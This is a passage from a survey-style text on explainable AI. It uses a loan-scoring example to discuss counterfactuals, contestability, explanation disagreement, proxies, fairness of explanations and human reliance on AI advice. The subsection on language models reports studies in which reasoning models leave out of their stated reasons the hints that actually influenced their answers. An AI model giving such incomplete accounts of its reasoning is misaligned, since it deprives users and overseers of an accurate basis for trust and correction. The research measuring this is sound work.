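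With some models, even gradual progress is risky. A model might give applicants a higher score if they have spent two to four years in their job and a lower one after five, so an applicant could wait too long. The lender may also replace the model before he finishes making the change. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could agree by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated condition within a set period. This would protect the applicant, but the lender would have to honour advice from a model it may since have found to be wrong.

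Better advice would require the lender to know about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an *autonomy paradox*, because the lender would have to invade his privacy to respect his choices. The lender would also have to decide what is good for him, and could use that power to benefit itself, for instance by explaining how to qualify for the loan with the most profitable interest rate. Barocas and colleagues suggest a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the duty a lawyer owes a client, and say that lenders should at least disclose how they generate explanations.

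These objections matter less when the applicant wants to contest a past decision, since he doesn't have to change anything in his life. But selective disclosure is still a problem. A method that looks for features people can easily change will tend to leave out race, and may lead an applicant to believe his refusal depended only on things he could control.

### Three standards for a decision

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) compare a bank's decision with the bank's own standards to determine what an applicant would have to show to make the bank reverse it.

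The *normatively correct* decision follows the bank's basic principle of lending to people who will repay. The bank cannot know in advance who will repay, so it has to work with probabilities. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with details x will repay, and let τ be the threshold that reflects how much risk the bank accepts. The *epistemically correct* decision, the one the available facts justify, is to approve the loan if p(x) is above τ.

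The bank doesn't know the applicant's true probability of repaying, p, and can't be certain of the applicant's true details, x. Its *actual decision* relies on a model's estimate of p and the details in its file. A refusal can be wrong because of an error in either one. It can also be epistemically correct but normatively wrong, as when an applicant's prospects look hopeless but they later win the lottery and would have repaid the loan.

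Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels of contestability, from the strongest grounds for reversing a decision to the weakest:

| Level | What has gone wrong | What could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank refused someone who would have repaid | Facts the model ignored |
| Epistemic contestability | The bank refused someone whose true details justified approval | Wrong input data, or disagreement among equally good models |
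| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision for some similar set of details | A counterfactual or an anchor, combined with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for some similar set of details | LIME, combined with a sound intuition |

### What an error nearby can prove

An explanation may help people contest a decision by revealing something absurd about it. For example, Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on a public set of German credit records. The tree refused an applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382.

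If the applicant is right that such a small difference shouldn't matter, the model must be wrong about one of the two requests. The counterfactual doesn't show which one, so the bank can reply that it should have refused both. The tree was also a poor model, right 68% of the time when approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time, so the example can't show how common such absurdities are in real lending.

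A simple made-up example shows that the problem is general. A single feature runs from 0 to 1 and equals the true probability of repayment, so a bank with a threshold of 0.5 should approve people above 0.5. The bank's faulty model approves those between 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses an applicant at 0.2, and the nearest counterfactual is just above 0.25. These two cases are similar and deserve the same decision, so the applicant has found a real error. But the error is the approval just above 0.25, and his own refusal was correct.

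LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. In the same example, the true probability rises as the feature increases from 0.5 to 1, but the faulty model's estimate falls. LIME's explanation for someone at 0.6 would reveal this error in direction. If LIME matches the model closely enough, the error means that some of the estimates nearby must be wrong, but the model still correctly approves everyone close to 0.6.

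Anchors is a method that finds conditions, called an anchor, under which a model almost always makes the same decision. A refused applicant might compare his anchor with a rule he considers sound, such as that good savings are enough for approval. If the rule is sound and enough of the people it would approve also meet the anchor's conditions, the model must wrongly refuse at least one of them, though not necessarily him. If the rule covers him, it already shows that his refusal was wrong, so he doesn't need the anchor.

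These results concern evidence for overturning a decision. A nearby error might still justify a review, but Freiesleben and colleagues point out that most models make errors somewhere. A bank that reviewed a refusal whenever it found an error nearby could end up reviewing many sound refusals.

Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that the results also leave out moral objections. If an applicant would have received the loan had he been white, with everything else unchanged, he has a complaint about his own refusal, not merely about a similar case. Huang and Grote think he should be able to use that counterfactual even if a smaller change would also have got him the loan. Counterfactuals can therefore give strong grounds for contesting a decision when they involve a feature the bank had no right to use.

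### Evidence that could overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that bear more directly on the applicant's own case. One is disagreement among equally good models. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers a program starts from. Different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. In the loan example, a formula that subtracts 2 points instead of 3 for every €10,000 of debt might predict repayment just as well, but it would give the refused applicant 6 − 2 − 1 = 3 points, enough for the loan.

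Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 60 refuse him while 40 approve him. If he deserves the loan, 60 models are wrong, and if he doesn't, 40 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about him. Freiesleben and colleagues want banks to tell applicants about such splits, measured on a random sample of models chosen without regard to the applicant's details.

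The split shows that an arbitrary choice by the bank may have determined his outcome, which is a good reason for a person to review the case. It doesn't prove that he should have got the loan, or mean there is a 40% chance that the refusal was wrong. If he doesn't deserve the loan, the refusal was right, whatever the other 40 models would have decided.

An applicant can sometimes prove that a refusal was wrong by showing that the bank used incorrect data about him. If he can establish his true details, and the model would approve him on those details, the bank has to reverse the refusal or admit that it doesn't trust its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend showing people the data used about them and giving them *what-if access*, which lets them see the model's output for a limited number of alternative inputs.

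The remaining kind of evidence is relevant facts missing from the model's inputs. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan, whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the rating would have been lower if he weren't vegan. The rating presumably reflects the link between vegan diets and iron deficiency, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that in his case tends to give him too much iron. The counterfactual shows him which of the model's assumptions to challenge, though it doesn't prove the prediction wrong. He can make that challenge only because he knows some medicine.

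Freiesleben and colleagues defend the use of extra facts with a theorem that a decision-maker with perfectly accurate probabilities makes, on average, no more normatively incorrect decisions when it uses more information. The proof works for a bank that lends whenever repayment is more likely than not, but it can fail for a stricter bank. For example, a bank that requires a 90% chance of repayment might have 200 applicants who each have a 92% chance. It approves them all, and 16 default. A new fact then splits them into 100 people with a 99% chance and 100 with an 85% chance. The bank now approves only the first group and has one default, but it refuses 85 people who would have repaid. Its mistakes rise from 16 to 86, even though it loses less money. More information gives a better estimate for each person, which is a good reason to let Yaojun speak, but it does not always reduce the number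 of people a cautious institution wrongly turns away.

Freiesleben and colleagues also admit that this kind of challenge is hard to carry out. A bank usually has no model that includes the new fact, so the applicant has to argue that the fact matters, and the result depends on negotiation.

### A missed payment that never happened

Suppose the bank's scoring rule is sound, and the refused applicant is right that he paid on time in March. The only mistake is in his file:

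| Input | In the bank's file | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Income | €30,000 (6 points) | €30,000 (6 points) |
| Debt | €10,000 (−3 points) | €10,000 (−3 points) |
| Missed payments | 1 (−1 point) | 0 (0 points) |
| Score | 2 | 3 |
| Decision | Refuse | Approve |

The refusal was epistemically incorrect, because his true details justify a loan under the bank's own rule. It was also normatively incorrect if he would have repaid, which nobody knows yet. Looking for absurdities in the model would not have helped him, because the model has none.

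The bank could truthfully tell the applicant that €5,000 more income would have been enough. But this advice treats the wrongly recorded missed payment as correct. His income is correct in the file, so nothing in the letter gives him a reason to object. If he finds a better-paid job and reapplies, the bank will approve him with 3 points when he should have 4. He will probably conclude that the advice was good, and the error will stay in his file.

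If the bank instead gives him the missed-payment counterfactual, he can see at once that something is wrong, because he believes he already meets its condition. Proof from his old bank would give him grounds to have the decision reversed.

The standard search would choose the income counterfactual, because its distance is 0.5 and the missed payment's is 2. Wachter and colleagues defend their distance measure partly as a sensible way to look for errors in the data. This works if errors tend to be small compared with an input's usual spread. But when a bank wrongly records a missed payment, or confuses two people with the same name, the error can be large, and a search for the smallest change will tend not to find it.

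Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest a notice that lists the changes needed for approval, then tells people how to appeal if they think they already meet those conditions and how to reapply if they don't. This improvement is easy to make and would work well for the missed payment, but it wouldn't help if the notice mentioned only income.

Huang and Grote recommend asking people to confirm their data directly. This is the best solution for a formula with three inputs, and the bank could do it before making a decision. But some organisations hold tens of thousands of items about a person, and Wachter and colleagues point out that nobody can check that many without knowing which ones mattered. In that case, people need both the data and some indication of which items to check.

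### Letting people choose the questions

Because no single counterfactual suits every complaint, Huang and Grote propose letting people test several of their own, with help from a case worker. Kyle Behm, whom several employers rejected after a personality test, could have asked whether a better test result would have got him an interview. The employer could not have satisfied him by saying that he would have got one with a doctorate, which might be true but would be useless to him. Choosing the questions also protects people against *explanation hacking*, in which an organisation selects the explanations that suit it best.

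A single question to the tool could be enough for the refused applicant to discover that the bank's data differ from his own. He may not know that the bank has recorded a missed payment, so he wouldn't think to ask what would happen without one. But if the tool makes him enter all his details himself, he will type in an income of €30,000, a debt of €10,000 and no missed payments, and it will approve him. Since the bank refused him, it must have used different data. A tool that filled in the form from the bank's file would refuse him again, so the results wouldn't reveal the difference.

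Other complaints require more questions. A model might treat a non-white woman no better if she were a white woman or a non-white man, but better if she were a white man. Someone who suspects discrimination on two grounds therefore has three combinations to test. With ten grounds there are 1,023, too many to test by hand.

Huang and Grote accept that the number of questions must be limited, because enough answers could allow someone to reconstruct the model or infer private information. A limit doesn't protect every model equally. Anyone who knew that the loan score was a simple sum of points could work out the whole formula from four well-chosen questions, provided the tool returned scores. If it returned only "approve" or "refuse", each answer would reveal less, and the applicant whose record wrongly showed a missed payment would still learn what he needed.

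People may also not know what to ask. Behm knew he had bipolar disorder but may not have realised it was relevant to the test. A case worker could make the connection, much as a doctor asks about habits a patient hasn't thought to mention. Such help is the most useful part of the proposal and probably the most expensive. Huang and Grote don't settle how much cost is acceptable, but they warn against treating counterfactuals as a cheap solution on their own.

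*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) makes a similar proposal and examines 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the cases that had ended, people who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, while those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart attributes the difference largely to selection, since people with stronger cases are more likely both to obtain evidence and to succeed. The coding may also have widened the gap, because Stewart classified the cases alone and counted borderline ones as having partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system. The figures therefore can't show that giving people access would help them win.

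Evidence is also of little use unless somebody has to act on it. Stewart describes people who have proof but nowhere to appeal, reviewers who follow no clear standard, and a credit bureau that admits an error but leaves the record unchanged. Even if the refused applicant ran the right test and brought proof from his old bank, he would still need someone at the new bank with the authority to correct his file and approve the loan.

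## Whether explanations show how a system decided and whether it was fair

An applicant who contests a bank's refusal needs the bank's explanation to describe the decision correctly. Researchers can test whether it does before anyone reads it, by comparing it with the system's actual behaviour, with other explanations of the same output, or with the explanations that other groups of people receive.

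### When methods disagree

Even the loan score, with only three inputs, has more than one correct explanation. Income is the largest factor in the raw points for income, debt and the missed payment (6, −3 and −1), but debt is the largest in the comparison with the average applicant (−1, −1.5 and −0.5).

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies to find out how common such conflicts are. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 said they had often run into disagreements. Nearly all thought that the sizes of attributions from different methods weren't comparable, and instead compared which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. One recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy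 contributed to the refusal in one explanation and counted against the refusal in another.

The researchers turned these criteria into six measures, where a lower value means more disagreement. The last column shows their values for the two explanations of the loan score. The first four measures use the top two inputs, and the other two use all three.

| Measure | What it compares | Loan example |
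|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top inputs in common | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share in common and in the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share in common and with the same direction | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and direction | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Overall similarity of the rankings | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs in the same order | 0.67 |

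Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models trained on criminal records, credit applications, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the criminal records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. For the news articles, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. For the photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when both scored large patches of the image. But the rankings from two other methods, which scored single pixels, were almost uncorrelated.

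Some pairs of methods did agree consistently, and the loan formula suggests why. One family measures how steeply the score changes with each input, here 2 points per €10,000 of income, −3 per €10,000 of debt and −1 per missed payment. Another also takes account of the applicant's own values, and multiplying by them gives the raw points, 6, −3 and −1. On the criminal records and credit data, methods agreed strongly within these families and disagreed strongly between them. Some disagreement therefore arises because the methods measure different things, and doesn't show that any of them is wrong. A letter that calls debt "the most important factor" without saying which measure it uses could mislead the applicant.

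Practitioners have no good way of choosing between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of them. About a third of the reasons people gave for preferring one explanation concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky, because an explanation is most useful when it reveals something unexpected. Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses described arbitrary rules of thumb or no solution, but this figure comes from only 14 people who had met such disagreements in their own work.

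*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would spare the applicant contradictory letters, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. A review, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), still lists disagreement between explanation methods among the field's main problems.

### Proxies for a protected trait

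*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 175 articles and found seven recurring claims about how explanations promote fairness. Many of the claims didn't specify the kind of fairness. The survey also shows that a low attribution for race or gender doesn't guarantee, as some articles assumed, *demographic parity*, which requires a system to approve the same share of each group.

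Suppose the bank starts subtracting 2 points from anyone who lives in the south of the city, and that 200 applicants would otherwise have 4 points each. Of these applicants, 100 belong to an ethnic majority and 100 to a minority, and 20 of the majority and 80 of the minority live in the south. The bank therefore refuses 20% of the majority and 80% of the minority. Ethnicity isn't in the formula, so its attribution is zero in all 200 explanations.

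The district is a *proxy*, an input that stands in for a protected trait. "Fairness through unawareness" is the idea that a system is fair if it does not explicitly use protected traits. As *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out, any system that leaves the trait out of its inputs meets this definition, whatever information its other inputs carry.

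Researchers disagree about what counts as a proxy. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) requires only that part of a model influences the output and is statistically associated with the trait. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) cites a stricter definition from the US Federal Reserve, under which an input is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely because of its association with the trait. If people in the south repay less often regardless of ethnicity, the district is a proxy under the first definition but not the second. The 2026 paper also describes *complex proxies*, sets of inputs linked to the trait in combination. These are harder to spot in a table of attributions because each input may have only a small share.

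A high weight on a protected trait doesn't prove unfairness either. Deck and colleagues give the example of predicting college success from standardised test scores. Some students can afford training and repeat attempts, so the same score may mean different things in different groups, and a model that takes group membership into account may be fairer. Automatically removing every sensitive input could therefore make a model less fair.

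Counterfactuals can also miss a model's indirect use of race or ethnicity. In the law-school example, changing a student's race showed that the model used race directly. But in the district example, changing only an applicant's ethnicity would never change the decision, because the applicant would still live in the same district.

*Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) makes a more optimistic case. It proposes using SHAP values, calculated for a whole dataset, to detect and measure discrimination. This could work in the district example. Living in the north adds 1 point relative to the average applicant's score, and living in the south subtracts 1. The average SHAP value for district is therefore +0.6 for the majority and −0.6 for the minority, which accounts for the entire 1.2-point gap between the groups' average scores.

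However, anyone with the data to calculate this could find the disparity more simply by counting refusals by group. The attributions are more useful afterwards, for identifying which input is behind the disparity. They can't show whether the bank has a good enough reason to use that input. Nor can they supply every component of procedural fairness, such as correctability, which Deck and colleagues mention and which requires an appeal process. Whether explanations make people feel fairly treated is a separate question that only experiments with people can answer.

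### Less accurate explanations for some groups

Explanations may be worse for some people than for others. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured *fidelity*, which is how closely a simple explanation model reproduces a black box's outputs. Fidelity is a limited test of faithfulness, because the simple model can reach the same outputs in a different way. They used four datasets, covering income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending.

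Many of the gaps in fidelity between groups were small, but some were large. When LIME explained a neural network that predicted who would pass the bar exam, fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21 percentage points below the average. For a network that predicted high incomes, fidelity for men and women also differed by 21 points. On the reoffending data, the difference between racial groups was about 2 points. The worst-served group was not always the minority.

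SHAP had no gaps when it used every input, because its attributions add up to the model's output by design. Gaps appeared when it used fewer inputs, so they could also arise when a bank gives applicants only two or three reasons.

Unequal errors can also make a system look fairer than it is, even when average fidelity is high. Suppose a black box approves 60% of men and 40% of women. An imitation copies every decision about men but approves an additional 10% of women, for a total of 50%. If there are equal numbers of men and women, the imitation matches 95% of the black box's decisions, but the gap in approval rates appears to be 10 points when it is really 20. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, the apparent gap differs from the real one by exactly the difference between the two groups' average errors.

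Attempts to close the gaps had mixed results. Giving extra weight to the cases that LIME's simple models got wrong helped on three of the four datasets. Balancing the number of examples from each group did little for decision-tree explanations, and in one case made the gap much larger. Fairer black boxes usually had smaller gaps, but they can have serious drawbacks. One bar exam model gave the groups almost equal pass rates but predicted that over 99% of students would pass.

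Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, propose a general standard that covers more than fidelity. Let E(X) be the explanation for a person with features X, let x be the values of the features relevant to the task, and let A be the protected trait. Explanations are fair if, for any two groups a and b,

P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = b)

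People who are alike in every relevant way should receive the same range of explanations regardless of their group. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two applicants who differ only in their group and both get a loan. The model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income. Counting approvals would not reveal this difference.

Anyone applying the standard has to decide which features are relevant, and Popoola and Sheppard exclude proxies. The bank and a minority applicant could disagree about whether the district is a relevant feature or a proxy, and they can't use the formula to settle it.

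Popoola and Sheppard also derive five requirements, or axioms, from the standard and earlier research. One is that the overall distribution of explanations should not vary systematically between groups. This requirement is questionable because faithful explanations in the district example would mention the south much more often to minority applicants, and that pattern reveals the problem. Another axiom requires that all groups be equally able to understand, contest and act on their explanations. Popoola and Sheppard say that no existing metric captures this.

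Their boldest claim is that a post hoc method that sees only a system's inputs and outputs can never certify that the system's reasoning is fair, because a fair and an unfair system can have identical explanations. They sketch a proof. If they are right, a reassuring explanation from such a method cannot by itself show that the system's reasoning is fair, but a troubling one can still be a good reason to investigate.

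### When giver and receiver have opposed interests

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that the value of post-hoc explanations depends on who uses them. Developers looking for a fault all want the most informative explanation. A bank that has refused a loan, however, knows that the applicant may use its explanation against it. In a long relationship, the bank would risk losing the applicant's trust by misleading him, but it has less reason to worry about this if the refusal letter is their only contact, as it may be.

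The conflict matters because a complex model rarely has one true reason for an output. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person when they used a common credit dataset and a typical black-box model. On another dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their explanations could be quite different even where they agreed. In a constructed example, changing the comparison group shifted almost all the importance from one input to another for the same person and model. Any of these explanations may be defensible, so a bank can choose the one that suits it without saying anything false. An organisation can also deliberately produce explanations that make its system look fairer than it is.

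Bordt and colleagues also compared two models of the same type, one that classified breast tumours with 96% accuracy and one trained on random labels. Their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart, so a detailed SHAP chart is no evidence that the model behind it has learned anything.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a regulator with permission to query a system should ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly, using data she chooses. This is good advice for a regulator, who could find the disparity between districts without reading the bank's letters. But the applicant usually can't run such tests. Bordt and colleagues consider post hoc explanations either trivial or harmful when interests conflict, which seems too strong, since the missed-payment counterfactual would help him find the error in his file. Their argument is stronger when applied to the reasons a bank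 leaves out of its explanations.

### What language models leave out of their reasons

A self-explanation is harder to check than an attribution because it doesn't come from a defined calculation. *Reasoning models* write out intermediate steps that people can read before the answer, but these steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer. To test this, researchers add a misleading hint to a question, select the cases where the hint influenced the answer, and check whether the model's text mentions the hint. In lending, the hint might be a note in the applicant's file that a manager would prefer a refusal.

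*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports such tests on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 10,506 cases where the hint had influenced the answer, the models mentioned it as follows:

| Where the text mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

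About two thirds of the final answers therefore left out something that had influenced them. If these rates applied to a bank's letters, most applicants would never learn about the manager's note, although a supervisor who could read the reasoning would usually find some trace of it. The rates may overstate how often the influence was disclosed, because they are based on keyword searches, and a text can mention a hint without admitting that it affected the answer.

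*Lie to Me* (2026) found the same kind of omission across several model families, at widely varying rates. Models acknowledged hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking rules. This is a concern in everyday use because people often reveal the answer they hope for.

Omissions also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for answers that depended on an illogical shortcut the model hadn't acknowledged. Human checkers confirmed such shortcuts in 13 of 69 questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 5 of 114 for the same model with reasoning mode on, and 2 of 172 for DeepSeek R1. Newer models have since replaced these, and their rates may differ.

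The 2025 paper suggests that the strongest models were aware of their errors, because when shown their own work in a separate conversation, they labelled a step as illogical in every confirmed case. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did this for 40 of the 56 questions without a confirmed shortcut, so the labels are weak evidence of awareness. All these tests find only influences that the researchers planted or could recognise, so a model that passes them may still leave out other reasons.

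### Readable models and testable claims

For data as simple as a loan application, a readable model removes much of the uncertainty. An applicant who has the formula can make any comparison they like, not just the one the bank chose. A readable formula can still be unfair, since it might include a rule like "subtract 2 points for the south", but everyone can see the rule and dispute it.

In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) proposes putting a readable model between the language model and the decision, since nobody can replace a language model with a readable one. Experts would first draw up a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of the relevant facts and the probabilities that connect them. The language model would extract the facts from a person's documents, the network would do the reasoning, and a language model would put the result into words.

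The bank could do something similar with its formula. The applicant could then check how his three inputs produced 2 points, but not why the language model had classified a change of banks as a missed payment. The model that writes the letter could also add reasons the formula never used. Leonelli acknowledges that translating ordinary language into the network's fixed categories is an unsolved problem, and the proposal is still an untested design.

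Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that post hoc methods are often the only tools for language models, although one of them, Rudin, is the best-known critic of such methods. They want researchers to state what each explanation is for and to make claims that a test could prove false. "Debt was the most important factor" is hard to test unless "important" is defined, but anyone with access to the score can test "€5,000 less debt would have added 1.5 points".

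An analysis of 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 found that 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what the explanation should achieve and only 11% included a user study. These figures are approximate because a language model classified the papers, and it matched human judgments on 88% of a sample of only 25 answers. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a challenge. About three quarters still found explanations moderately or significantly helpful, but people with good experiences may have been more likely to respond.

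One objection is that deep learning also advanced through trial and error long before anyone had a theory of it. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could see their models' predictions improving, while explainability has no comparable sign of progress.

Explanation Cards put the idea of testable claims into practice. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 32-year-old whose bank tells her to increase her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34, assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that being two years older won't matter. With a complex model, either assumption could be false, and the explanation would not show this.

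A card adds the conditions under which the advice holds. On the paper's sample card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, the advice to an applicant is to save 100 marks. Saving more is also fine, but the advice holds only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account. The card also includes a warning that other changes, such as a new job, could alter the decision. Cards make the provider responsible for working out what an explanation means. They can also expose strange rules, since few applicants would expect a checking account to count against them.

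The refused applicant in the loan example would also benefit from a card. Earning €5,000 more, as advised, would bring him to exactly 3 points, so the card would have to include a warning that any additional debt would lead to another refusal. If a model is so complex that its advice holds only under very narrow conditions, the card should make that clear too.

But a card describes the model, not the accuracy of the applicant's file, so it could give stable advice based on a missed payment that never happened. It also does not show whether the model treats groups fairly, or require the bank to keep using the same model. Because the bank writes the card, the opposed interests remain that Bordt, who also co-wrote the cards proposal, describes with colleagues. A card does, however, contain definite claims that a supervisor who can query the system can check.

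## Experiments with people who use AI advice

An accurate explanation can still lead its reader to a worse decision. To test this, researchers give people advice from an AI system, explain the advice to only some of them, and compare the two groups' decisions. In the loan example, the participants would correspond to the loan officer, who sees the applicant's score and can overrule it.

### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

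Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, so an officer may distrust an AI's score but follow it anyway because her manager expects her to. Raees and Papangelis (2026) therefore argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that questionnaires about trust can't show whether people use AI advice well. Researchers have to compare what people did with whether the advice was right.

Trust can also have good or bad causes. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that trust in a system is always trust that it will do something in particular, which they call a contract. The officer might trust the score to predict repayment but not to treat ethnic groups alike. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it, and trust is *warranted* if that trustworthiness causes it. If the officer trusts the score because the software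 looks expensive, her trust is unwarranted, even if the score predicts repayment well.

Under this definition, researchers can test whether trust is warranted by measuring it, making the system better or worse, and measuring it again. The more trust rises or falls with the system's quality, the more of it was warranted. An explanation can help make trust warranted by showing people when to rely on a mediocre system. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is right only half the time but does better for some groups of people than for others. Someone who learns this from an explanation can follow the model for the groups where it does better and ignore it for the rest.

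More trust can make decisions worse even when the advice is mostly right. Suppose the score's advice is right for 70 of 100 applications and wrong for the other 30. The officer can only approve or refuse, so she decides correctly whenever she accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice. The bank then adds explanations that make her trust the advice more.

| | Right advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
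|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before explanations | 60 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| After explanations | 66 | 4 | 24 | 6 | 72 |

She now accepts 90 recommendations instead of 70, but only 6 of the extra 20 are right. She rejects right advice in 4 cases, down from 10 (underreliance), but accepts wrong advice in 24, up from 10 (overreliance). Because she trusts the score more, the explanations would look successful in a survey.

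### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

If readable models help people, seeing how a model works should make them better at catching its errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predictions, but the model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden.

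In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, those who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input black box. Following them more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants.

The model's formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms that the researchers had invented. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The result held in a second experiment, in which 750 new participants saw prices a tenth as high.

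In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula again made people worse at correcting the model if they saw no warning, but it made no significant difference for those who saw one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the most likely explanation is information overload, meaning that people reading the formula pay less attention to the apartment.

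Readable models can still help people find a model's weaknesses. The researchers could invent the misleading apartment only because they had read the formula and noticed how much it added for a bathroom. A bank's auditors could find weaknesses in a loan score in the same way. But for a loan officer working through a pile of applications, a warning that a case is unusual may be more useful than the formula.

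### When the person and the AI are equally good

By 2020, several experiments seemed to show that explanations improved decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one, people working alone could tell fake hotel reviews from real ones 51% of the time, compared with 75% for people with the AI's help and 87% for the AI alone. Steyvers and Kumar point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that when the AI is more accurate than the people it advises, they can improve simply by always following its advice. An explanation that makes them follow the advice more often will then seem to have improved their judgment.

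Bansal and colleagues therefore selected questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave a written argument for an exam answer. Some explanations came from the AI and others from human experts.

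On all three tasks, people with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, which researchers call *complementary performance*. But explanations added no significant benefit over showing the AI's confidence. They often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out in the average score.

The team also varied the explanation with the AI's confidence. When the AI was confident, participants saw the reasons for its answer, and when it was unsure, they also saw the reasons for the alternative. There were signs that this moved people's agreement with the AI in the right direction, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy.

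### Thinking first and checking cheaply

One account of these results is that people don't think hard enough about explanations, so they treat the presence of one as a sign of competence and accept the advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested *cognitive forcing functions* as a remedy in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). These are features of a task that interrupt quick judgments and prompt people to analyse the problem. The 199 participants chose substitutes for high-carbohydrate ingredients, with suggestions from a simulated AI. One design made people decide before they saw the suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only if they asked.

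These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing people the suggestion and an explanation, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A bank that chose its software by asking loan officers which version they preferred might therefore choose the one that led to the most mistakes. Most of the benefit went to participants with a high *need for cognition*, meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking.

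Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) give a different account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They think people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they stand to gain from it. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. Across five studies, 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. They made little difference when the maze was easy, because people could solve it themselves. Explanations that were harder to check increased overreliance, and higher pay for correct answers reduced it.

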